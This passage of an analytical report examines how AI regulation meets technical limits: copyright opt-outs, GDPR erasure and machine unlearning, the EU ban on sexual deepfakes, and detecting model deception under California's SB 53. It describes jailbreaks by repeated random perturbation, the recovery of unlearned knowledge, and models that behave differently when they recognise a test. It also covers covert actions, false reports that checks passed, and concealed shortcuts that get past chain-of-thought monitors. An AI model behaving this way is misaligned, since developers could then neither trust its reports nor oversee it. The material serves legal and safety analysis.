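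The copyright chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns this into practical commitments. Signatories agree not to circumvent paywalls and to exclude websites that authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. Their crawlers must follow widely adopted machine-readable signals, including robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of a website that crawlers should not fetch. Signatories must also accept complaints and take steps to prevent infringing output. The Code is voluntary, and xAI signed only its security chapter, as Blankvoort and colleagues note.

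A robots.txt file applies to a website, not to every copy of a work. Suppose a photographer blocks AI crawlers from her own site, but a magazine that licensed one of her pictures allows them, and so does a forum where a fan has posted the same picture. A crawler can obey all three sites' files and still collect two copies, because her refusal appears only on her own site.

The photographer could attach the reservation to the image file as metadata, but it would be as easy to lose as the metadata that marks AI output. A registry of digital fingerprints would be more robust. She would submit the picture, and developers would compare everything they collect with the registered fingerprints. A fingerprint that changes with every pixel would miss a cropped copy, but one loose enough to catch it would sometimes match a different photograph of the same monument. Text is even harder to match, because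 a translation or close paraphrase may share few exact words with the original.

Opt-outs can also come too late. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions had appeared within a year. C4 dates from 2019, so existing copies contained pages that their owners had since closed to crawlers.

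Whether a reservation of rights counts as machine-readable may depend on the technology available. When a photographer sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a reservation in ordinary English might be enough because AI can now read it. The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025, because the photographer had not shown that software could have acted on such a reservation in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph.

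Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy, so it is closer to a duty of effort than to a guarantee that no reserved work enters a training set. A provider that checks robots.txt and filters known copies has a good argument that it complies. The photographer still loses out when the provider misses a copy. Tighter rules would also have drawbacks. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that stricter reservations make data harder to obtain, and that individual licensing cannot reach most of the content that developers use. It proposes collective payment to creators, which would not depend on tracing each copy.

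### When a model contains personal data

The right to deletion in Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, for example if the person has withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on. Unless an exception applies, such as the one for freedom of expression, the organisation must actually erase the data, and reasonable efforts are not enough. The article refers to available technology and cost only where it requires an organisation that has published data to inform others who hold copies.

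Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate, is closer to a duty of effort, because the organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. Neither article applies to a model's weights unless the weights contain personal data, and data protection authorities have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words.

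The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely either to extract personal training data from it or to obtain such data, even unintentionally, through ordinary queries. Authorities must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use and assess each model individually.

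The Opinion lists resistance to membership inference and extraction among the evidence a developer can offer that a model is anonymous. The weakness of membership inference therefore helps developers make that case, and it also makes it harder for authors to prove that a developer used their work. But a low average success rate for these attacks does not show that everyone is safe. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, so a person whose phone number is on hundreds of pages faces a greater risk than the average suggests.

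### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Let A be the training method, D the full data set and F the data to forget. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as A(D \ F), a model trained from the start without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Retraining without F satisfies this definition automatically.

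Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into shards, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers. To delete one record, they retrain only the model that was trained on it. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues developed this approach, called SISA, in work published in 2021. It works poorly for large language models because each small model learns from only a fraction of the data. Deleting text that appears in several shards also requires retraining several models. If 40 copies of an article are scattered at random across 20 shards, about 17 of the shards will contain at least one.

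Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One simple method reverses the usual training step for the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable, and continues normal training on other material to preserve the model's general abilities. Another method, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich at Microsoft used in 2023, trained Llama 2 7B to replace distinctive Harry Potter passages with generic continuations. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), whereas the model's original training had taken 184,000 GPU-hours. The books' content seemed to be gone from the altered model. But Aengus Lynch and colleagues found in 2024 that it performed about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about Harry Potter.

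In 2023, Vaidehi Patil and colleagues edited facts out of a language model called GPT-J and then recovered 38% of them. They counted a fact as recovered if it appeared on a short list of candidate answers. Some of their attacks read the network's intermediate layers, where traces of a fact can survive even after it is gone from the final answer.

In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They made a model unlearn a group of facts, then retrained it on some of them and asked about the rest. The rest could not be inferred from the retraining facts, so a correct answer had to come from information still in the weights. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

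Developers can even restore unlearned knowledge by accident when they round a model's weights to fewer digits, which they often do so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits raised that figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

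These experiments used fairly small models, and most of the attacks required access to the weights, which users of a closed chatbot don't have. The results are stronger evidence against approximate unlearning for downloadable models than for closed services. More thorough methods need more computing power. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to imitate the behaviour of one that had undergone unlearning, without copying the hidden traces left in it. In small-scale tests, the new network resisted recovery as well as a model retrained without the data, but the method still took 60% to 80% of the computing power of retraining.

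### One erasure request, three responses

Suppose a dentist was once a suspect in a fraud case and a court later acquitted her. Forty copies of an old news story about the accusation were in the training data of a chatbot, which repeats the story when people ask about her. She asks the company to erase it, and her request is valid under Article 17. If the model is the size of Llama 3.1 70B, training took about 7 million GPU-hours, according to Meta. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the company's options look roughly like this:

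| Response | Computing cost | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the story | $14 million | The new model learns nothing from the copies the company found | Copies the company missed, and older versions of the model still in use |
| Approximate unlearning, allowing 100 GPU-hours | $200 | The chatbot usually stops repeating the story | Traces in the weights that further training or rounding may revive |
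| Output filter | Close to zero | The service blocks answers that link her name to fraud | The unchanged weights, and answers that describe her without naming her |

Retraining would occupy 16,000 GPUs for about 18 days. If the company retrained once to handle 10,000 requests, each request would cost $1,400. But the GDPR gives it one month to tell her what action it has taken, or three in complex cases. Retraining every three months would cost $56 million a year for this model alone. Companies regularly train new models, so removing the story from the stored data would at least keep it out of the next one.

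Even perfect retraining might not solve the dentist's problem. A chatbot that searches the web could find the story again, and a model that has information about her court appearance might produce the false claim that the court convicted her.

A filter is much faster but can be crude. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. The filter prevented that falsehood but also blocked harmless answers about anyone else called Brian Hood.

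If the model contains her personal data, a literal reading of Article 17 favours retraining. But *Opinion 28/2024* judges whether a model is anonymous by how likely people are to extract personal data from it. A company that controls access to its model's weights could plausibly argue that unlearning and a filter together make extraction so unlikely that the weights no longer contain personal data about her. The argument fails for a downloadable model, because anyone can run the model without the filter and try to reverse the unlearning.

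### How regulators have handled complaints

Authorities have so far accepted less than exact deletion. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in March 2023. One condition for its return was that OpenAI let people correct false information about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI replied that it could not yet make corrections but would offer erasure, and the service resumed in April. Nobody required OpenAI to retrain the model, so blocking an answer was enough in practice.

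The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT task force was stricter in principle, stating in its May 2024 report that companies cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a breach of the GDPR. It also found that warning users about possible errors helps transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

Complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb have tested that position. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian data protection authority passed the complaint to the Irish one, which was still handling it in March 2025. That month noyb filed another complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT could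 search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

Holmen's case shows why accuracy can be harder to achieve than erasure. The model invented the murder story and mixed it with true details such as his home town, so there may have been no false document to remove from the training data. Exact unlearning would produce a model trained without the chosen documents, but that model could still make up a crime.

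Regulators can order a company to delete the whole model, which is always technically possible. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. *Opinion 28/2024* also accepts that authorities may order the deletion of a model whose developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, if milder measures are not enough. But deleting a general-purpose model used by millions would be hard to justify as a proportionate response to one person's valid request, so the dentist is more likely to get a filter.

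## Guaranteeing that a system will not produce forbidden output

An output filter is one of the main safeguards that companies can use to comply with the newest ban in the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market an AI system in the EU that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Earlier EU law dealt with such deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). The issue drew wide attention in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of these images, including some of children (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

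The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, according to Jarovsky.

Providers of apps built to undress people in photographs face no capability gap under the EU ban, because they can comply by shutting down. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. The week before, 81 members of the Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

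A general image generator is harder to judge, because the ban covers it only if the forbidden output is foreseeable, the output is "reproducible" without "significant technical modification", and the provider's safeguards are inadequate.

### What "reliably prevent" requires

The European Union's amending regulation describes the provider's duty in several ways, some closer to a duty of result and others to a duty of effort.

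| Passage | What the provider needs | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, on the aim | Safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material | Result |
| Article 5, on the means | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Effort |
| Recital 12, on prevention | State-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood | Effort, with a result to prove |
| Recital 12, on circumvention | Corrections that are reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it | Effort |
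| Recital 14, on proportionality | Only "reasonable and adequate" measures | Effort |

If users try to make forbidden images 100,000 times a day on one service, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of the attempts, the service still produces 100 such images a day. A court that stressed "reliably prevent" might find a breach, while one that stressed "sufficiently reduce" might not.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that courts read the articles in the light of the recitals, and recital 14 favours the lenient reading. The recital justifies the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression partly because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. A court that required a guarantee would undermine that justification.

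Recital 12 requires measures that match the state of the art and also demonstrably work. If every company's filter failed often, a provider could match its competitors and still be in breach. This is stricter than the Act's high-risk duties when read leniently, since following the best recognised practice may then be enough.

The word "reproducible" probably excludes an image that nobody can obtain again. It does cover a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request to get past the safeguards, if it keeps working. Under the recital, providers should prepare for foreseeable circumvention of this kind.

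Neither the article nor the recital defines "significant technical modification". This matters for models that anyone can download, because users can adapt them with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes how the model behaves. People can make a LoRA from a few images on an ordinary computer and share it separately from the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found about 35,000 add-ons on public platforms that could generate non-consensual images of particular people. If loading a ready-made LoRA is not a significant modification, the publisher of an open model may have to prevent output it has no control over. If it is, the ban on providers does not hold the publisher responsible for a common method of abuse, although it still covers whoever markets the adapted system.

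The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Some other legislatures have avoided the question of reliability by focusing on intent. In England and Wales, a 2026 law makes it a crime to create or supply an image generator made to produce child abuse material. Texas prohibits AI systems developed with that sole intent. Neither rule requires the maker of a general image generator to guarantee anything. However, prosecutors must prove intent, and Mai and colleagues point out that this may be difficult when the only evidence is a model on a seized computer, without advertisements or prompts that show its purpose.

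### Article 15 and three American rules

Article 15 of the AI Act mixes qualified and unqualified duties. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but the requirement to resist attackers has no such qualifier. The next sentence softens that requirement by calling for security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

The Digital Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This applies only as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers Article 15's requirements. The rule reduces duplicate paperwork, but a declaration does not stop a slightly altered image from fooling the system.

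California's SB 1047 concerned much greater harms. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it aimed to prevent them from helping to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An earlier version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. This wording suggests that developers must have good grounds for confidence in the outcome, which nobody knew how to obtain for a new and more capable model. In August 2024 legislators changed the requirement to "reasonable care", the standard of negligence law, which depends on what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available.

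The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Developers can do this for a model on their own servers but not for one that other people have downloaded. The first draft seemed to cover copies in anyone's possession. Legislators later limited the requirement to models under the developer's control, which made it achievable but excluded downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

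SB 243, another Californian law, has applied since January 2026. It bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. Because the law requires a protocol for preventing such content, not success in preventing it, one harmful reply does not by itself seem to prove a breach. New York's law on AI companions makes the standard explicit by requiring "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. Under SB 243, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. This assumes that software can measure it from a chat, where a user may be joking, quoting a song or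 hiding real distress.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be "truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Read literally, the truthfulness requirement means a model must always be truthful, and every current model would breach it because all of them sometimes state falsehoods. There is no agreed way to measure neutrality. A tester can send a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compare the answers, but must first decide whether equal treatment means equal length, equal enthusiasm or equal accuracy.

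The order itself reduces the gap by telling the White House budget office to take technical limitations into account and to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as evaluations and the standing instructions they give a model. The office issued its guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. In practice, a vendor can meet much of the duty by describing its model, even if the model is sometimes wrong.

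### What 10,000 clean tests prove

A provider that wants to show its safeguards work will normally test them, and a simple formula shows how little a perfect result proves. Let p be the probability that the system fails on one request. The probability that n independent tests all pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean run is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

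p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The next table applies it to a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
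| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests cannot show this. To rule out more than one failure a day with 95% confidence, the provider would need to run 300 million tests without a failure and have a way to grade every output correctly. It would have to start again after any update that might affect the model's behaviour.

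### Users who search for failures

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the system will receive. This might be reasonable for spelling mistakes, but people who want forbidden output do not send random requests.

If one request in 10,000 is an attempt to obtain a forbidden image and half of these attempts succeed, the service with 100 million daily requests produces 5,000 forbidden images a day. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only one attempt on average and no successful attempt about 61% of the time, so the provider could easily see a perfect result. If somebody then posts a working jailbreak online and attempts rise to one request in 100, the unchanged model would produce 500,000 forbidden images a day, even if the success rate stays the same. That is nearly 17 times the upper bound from the clean test.

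Providers therefore also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. This gives a better idea of how it responds to hostile users, but a count of blocked attacks doesn't give a failure rate for real attackers, who learn from each refusal and try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

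In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts could get harmful answers from AI models. Their software sent up to 10,000 versions of each harmful request, with random changes such as shuffled letters and switched capitals. GPT-4o eventually gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both models are old, and a company that monitors its accounts could notice thousands of strange messages. But the experiment shows that many attackers can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

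### Measured refusal and detection rates

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The best models now almost always refuse single requests that plainly break the rules. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model responded safely to more than 99% of such requests, and the company has since released stronger models.

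The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though they were becoming harder to find. For questions about biological weapons, the time experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version of its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. A safeguard like this deters most people but does not guarantee that nobody will get through.

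Image services vary much more. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images. About 70% complied, and the other 30% refused because of some kind of safeguard. Many of the services that complied may never have tried to refuse, so the figure is better evidence of how few companies install safeguards than of how well safeguards can work. Installed safeguards can still fail. Köver notes that users can get around the blocks that OpenAI and Google place on requests for nude images of real people.

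Conversations about self-harm are difficult for a different reason, because the user may need help rather than a refusal. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% before the update. Ordinary chats are usually easier, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to them. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a much lower failure rate would affect many of them.

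Companies that host their own models can also look for misuse after it happens. This is useful, but when misuse is rare, most alerts are false. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million daily requests are abusive. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would raise about 950 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones. Checking each alert for two minutes would take more than 3,300 hours a day. The company can reduce this work by looking for accounts with repeated alerts, although a nurse or a crime novelist may also trigger many. Recital 12 mentions tracking and reporting misuse only as something that providers with effective control over a system could do, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model in this way.

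### When the test itself may be illegal

To show that a safeguard works, a tester has to try to make it fail. If the test produces child sexual abuse material, the tester may have committed a crime. Mai and colleagues found no legal exemption in the United States for testing whether a system can produce it. The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise approved organisations to run such tests in England and Wales, but the scheme was not yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote in November.

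Recital 13 of the Digital Omnibus only partly addresses this problem. It allows red-teaming to check a system's compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a legitimate reason to handle the material. It does not create that defence. A company could therefore have to show that its safeguards work in a country whose criminal law does not clearly allow it to test them.

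Tests for intimate images of adults are easier to arrange because the ban covers only images made without the person's consent, so a provider can use photographs of volunteers. These tests don't fully show how the system would respond to requests for images of a celebrity, whose face the model may have learned from thousands of photographs.

For child abuse material, developers usually rely on proxies, such as testing for lawful adult content. A good result on a proxy may not carry over to the real material. Removing every illegal image from the training data may still leave a model able to produce new ones, because models can combine things they have learned separately. Removing adult nudity as well is safer. But Mai and colleagues report that editing part of an image can restore a capability for nudity that unlearning seemed to have removed, so testing one function of a system may not reveal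 what several can do together.

Researchers are developing tests that generate no images. One feeds random noise through a model with an add-on file and examines the activations for signs that the add-on was designed to make abuse material. This could help a website screen uploads, but it detects specialised files and cannot show how often a general image generator would fail under attack.

### What formal verification can prove

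Formal verification can guarantee that a system has a property by proving it mathematically for every input in a defined set. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to experimental neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that within set ranges a network would never advise that no action was needed when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

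The proof works because each neuron in these networks is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its input forward. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear formula that software can check. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to check one at a time, so the software rules out large groups together. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

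Other methods handle larger networks by proving less. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) ran an image classifier on many noisy copies of a photograph and took the most common answer. They could then calculate how much an attacker could change the original without changing the result. They certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs against changes up to a certain total size. Spread evenly over a typical image, that total would change each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. The guarantee is statistical and applies only to small changes to a particular photograph, so it does not cover an attacker who uses a different one.

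A similar idea works for some attacks on language models. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request to confuse a safety filter. Their method deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs the filter on every shortened version. One of those versions must be the original request, so the attack is certain to fail if the filter recognises that request as harmful. But the method guarantees nothing if the filter misses the original request, or if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

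Better software and more computing power may extend these proofs to much larger models. The harder problem for Article 5 is stating what to prove. A collision-avoidance rule can be written in terms of distances and speeds, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person. Mai and colleagues note that there is no agreement even on how closely a generated face must resemble someone to make that person identifiable. Two identical images can also differ in whether the person consented, so consent cannot be defined from the image alone.

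A provider can avoid part of this problem today by enforcing a broader and simpler rule, although this makes the product less useful. For example, it could refuse to edit any photograph of a person, or limit a support chatbot to 200 replies that clinicians have approved. The chatbot could still give an unsuitable reply, but it could not write a new harmful one. Engineers can also prove that conventional software sends every image through a filter before a user sees it, though not that the filter will classify the image correctly.

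### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Regulators approve medicines and aircraft without proof that they will never cause harm. That is a good reason not to read "reliably prevent" as an absolute guarantee, but a weaker reason to accept the evidence that AI providers can currently offer.

For large passenger aircraft, regulators interpret the rule on catastrophic system failures as allowing roughly one per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this target, because the statistical rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same point about flight software in 1993. Engineers rely instead on known failure rates for components, strict development processes and backup systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will rarely fail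 in the same hour. Two AI filters give less protection than their separate error rates suggest, because developers often train them on similar data and the same disguised request may get past both.

Medicines are a closer match, because researchers often do not fully understand how they work. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one in 10,000. Regulators accept this if the expected benefits outweigh the risks, then collect reports from doctors and patients and can withdraw the medicine. Trials are informative because the drug stays the same and patients are not trying to make it fail. Opioid painkillers are an exception, since some people crush or dissolve tablets to get a stronger effect. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe tablets as abuse-deterrent if they meaningfully reduce abuse, even if they do not fully prevent it. This is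 similar to recital 12's "sufficiently reduce", but the agency can check the claim against years of data on real abuse.

The provider of a hosted model can record how a safeguard failed and correct it for every user the same day, which no drug manufacturer can do with tablets already sold. But AI has no agreed failure rate, no standard way to measure that rate under attack, and no means of recalling downloaded models. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a tablet has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home.

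## Detecting that a model is deceiving its developer

A model that behaves differently in tests may be misleading its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

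The law is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Before passing the law, legislators dropped independent audits, limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

### The conditions for a report

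Three of the four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Only deception can be reportable before anyone gets hurt, so it could give the state an early warning. But the text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes deception reportable only when several conditions all hold.

| Condition | What the developer would have to establish |
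|---|---|
| The model used "deceptive techniques" | It misled somebody rather than making a mistake |
| It used them against the developer | The target was the company, not only a customer |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | The deception served to get around a safeguard |
| This happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | It occurred in ordinary use, in training or in a test of something else |
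| It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" | A disaster had become significantly more likely |

The last condition is demanding because a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. If a coding agent hid a failed test from its developer, the developer could reasonably conclude that this did not make such an incident more likely. There is no agreed way to estimate how much one false statement in a log changes that probability.

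Excluding evaluations makes sense because, if companies had to report every deception in a test, those that tested most would look the most dangerous and might test less. But the exclusion also keeps the clearest evidence out of the incident reports, because deception is easiest to prove in tests, where the testers know the truth and can repeat the experiment.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too. For a company near that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

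The reporting clause requires a developer to report an incident once it has discovered one, a duty of result that any company can fulfil. It does not require the developer to discover incidents, so a developer that cannot detect deception does not breach the clause, even though the state gets no early warning.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. All three laws also require safety frameworks (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), notes that RAISE applies from 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. A shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner but leaves less time to find out whether a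 suspicious output was deceptive.

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains in more detail the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It applies to companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| | SB 53 | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Deception that causes no harm | Reportable if every condition holds | No separate category |
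| Serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable only if it fits one of the four types | Report within 5 days |
| Somebody's death | Report within 15 days if it fits one of the four types | Report within 10 days |
| Testing for loss of control | As the company's own framework provides | Required |
| Outside evaluators | The company discloses how far it used them | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer |

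The Code's reporting periods start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. Signatories must look for the danger as well as report it. Kodama and Chen explain that outside evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days before release. After an incident, the company must analyse the root cause, which presupposes that it can explain what its model did.

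### Telling deception from error

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run 200 checks on new software. Twelve fail, but the agent reports that all 200 passed. It may have misread the log, or lost track of the early results during a long task. Its training may have rewarded favorable reports whether or not they were true. Or it may have produced the false report because an accurate one would have led the developer to intervene. Only the last explanation clearly fits SB 53, but the report would be the same in all four cases.

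Researchers usually call a model's false statement deceptive if the model had the correct information and the falsehood depends on what it would achieve, a definition that avoids the question of whether the model has intentions. A developer can test the second condition by rerunning the task with different consequences. If the model gives a false report in 40 of 100 runs when a failed check would end its task, but in only 3 of 100 when nothing depends on the result, a simple mistake is unlikely. If the figure is about 20 in both cases, error is more plausible.

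This method works best for short tasks that a developer can reproduce. A developer cannot exactly reproduce three days of an agent's exchanges with live websites. The model may also recognise that the new runs are tests.

SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovery to report, but it does not define discovery. The 15 days might start with the model's first false report, or only when repeated runs have ruled out a mistake. A cautious developer can report a suspicion early, because the law allows a company to amend its report later. But a less cautious developer has a reason to leave the investigation unfinished, since the deadline might not start until the investigation is complete.

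### Testing behaviour

The most direct way to look for deception is to give a model an opportunity and a reason to mislead, then compare what it does with what it reports. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, published results for models that OpenAI had trained to avoid covert actions. After this training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

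In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling the difference. More realistic tests help, but a developer cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the most important tests will always be partly artificial.

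### Reading the model's reasoning

A second AI model can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of deception. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. In their main comparison, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. However, the experiments on faithfulness found that models often leave what influenced them out of their chain of thought.

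Training can also remove evidence of deception from a model's written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved.

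A model that does not mention a shortcut is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and Google found the problem because it had another way to identify shortcuts. The result still matters for California's SB 53, because a company could discover fewer incidents by training its model not to write incriminating reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but SB 53 does not prohibit such penalties.

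### Probing internal activity

A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. The simplest kind calculates a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h values are the activations at one point in the network, and the w values are weights that researchers set by training the probe on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. If s is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer. The check takes very little compute and doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

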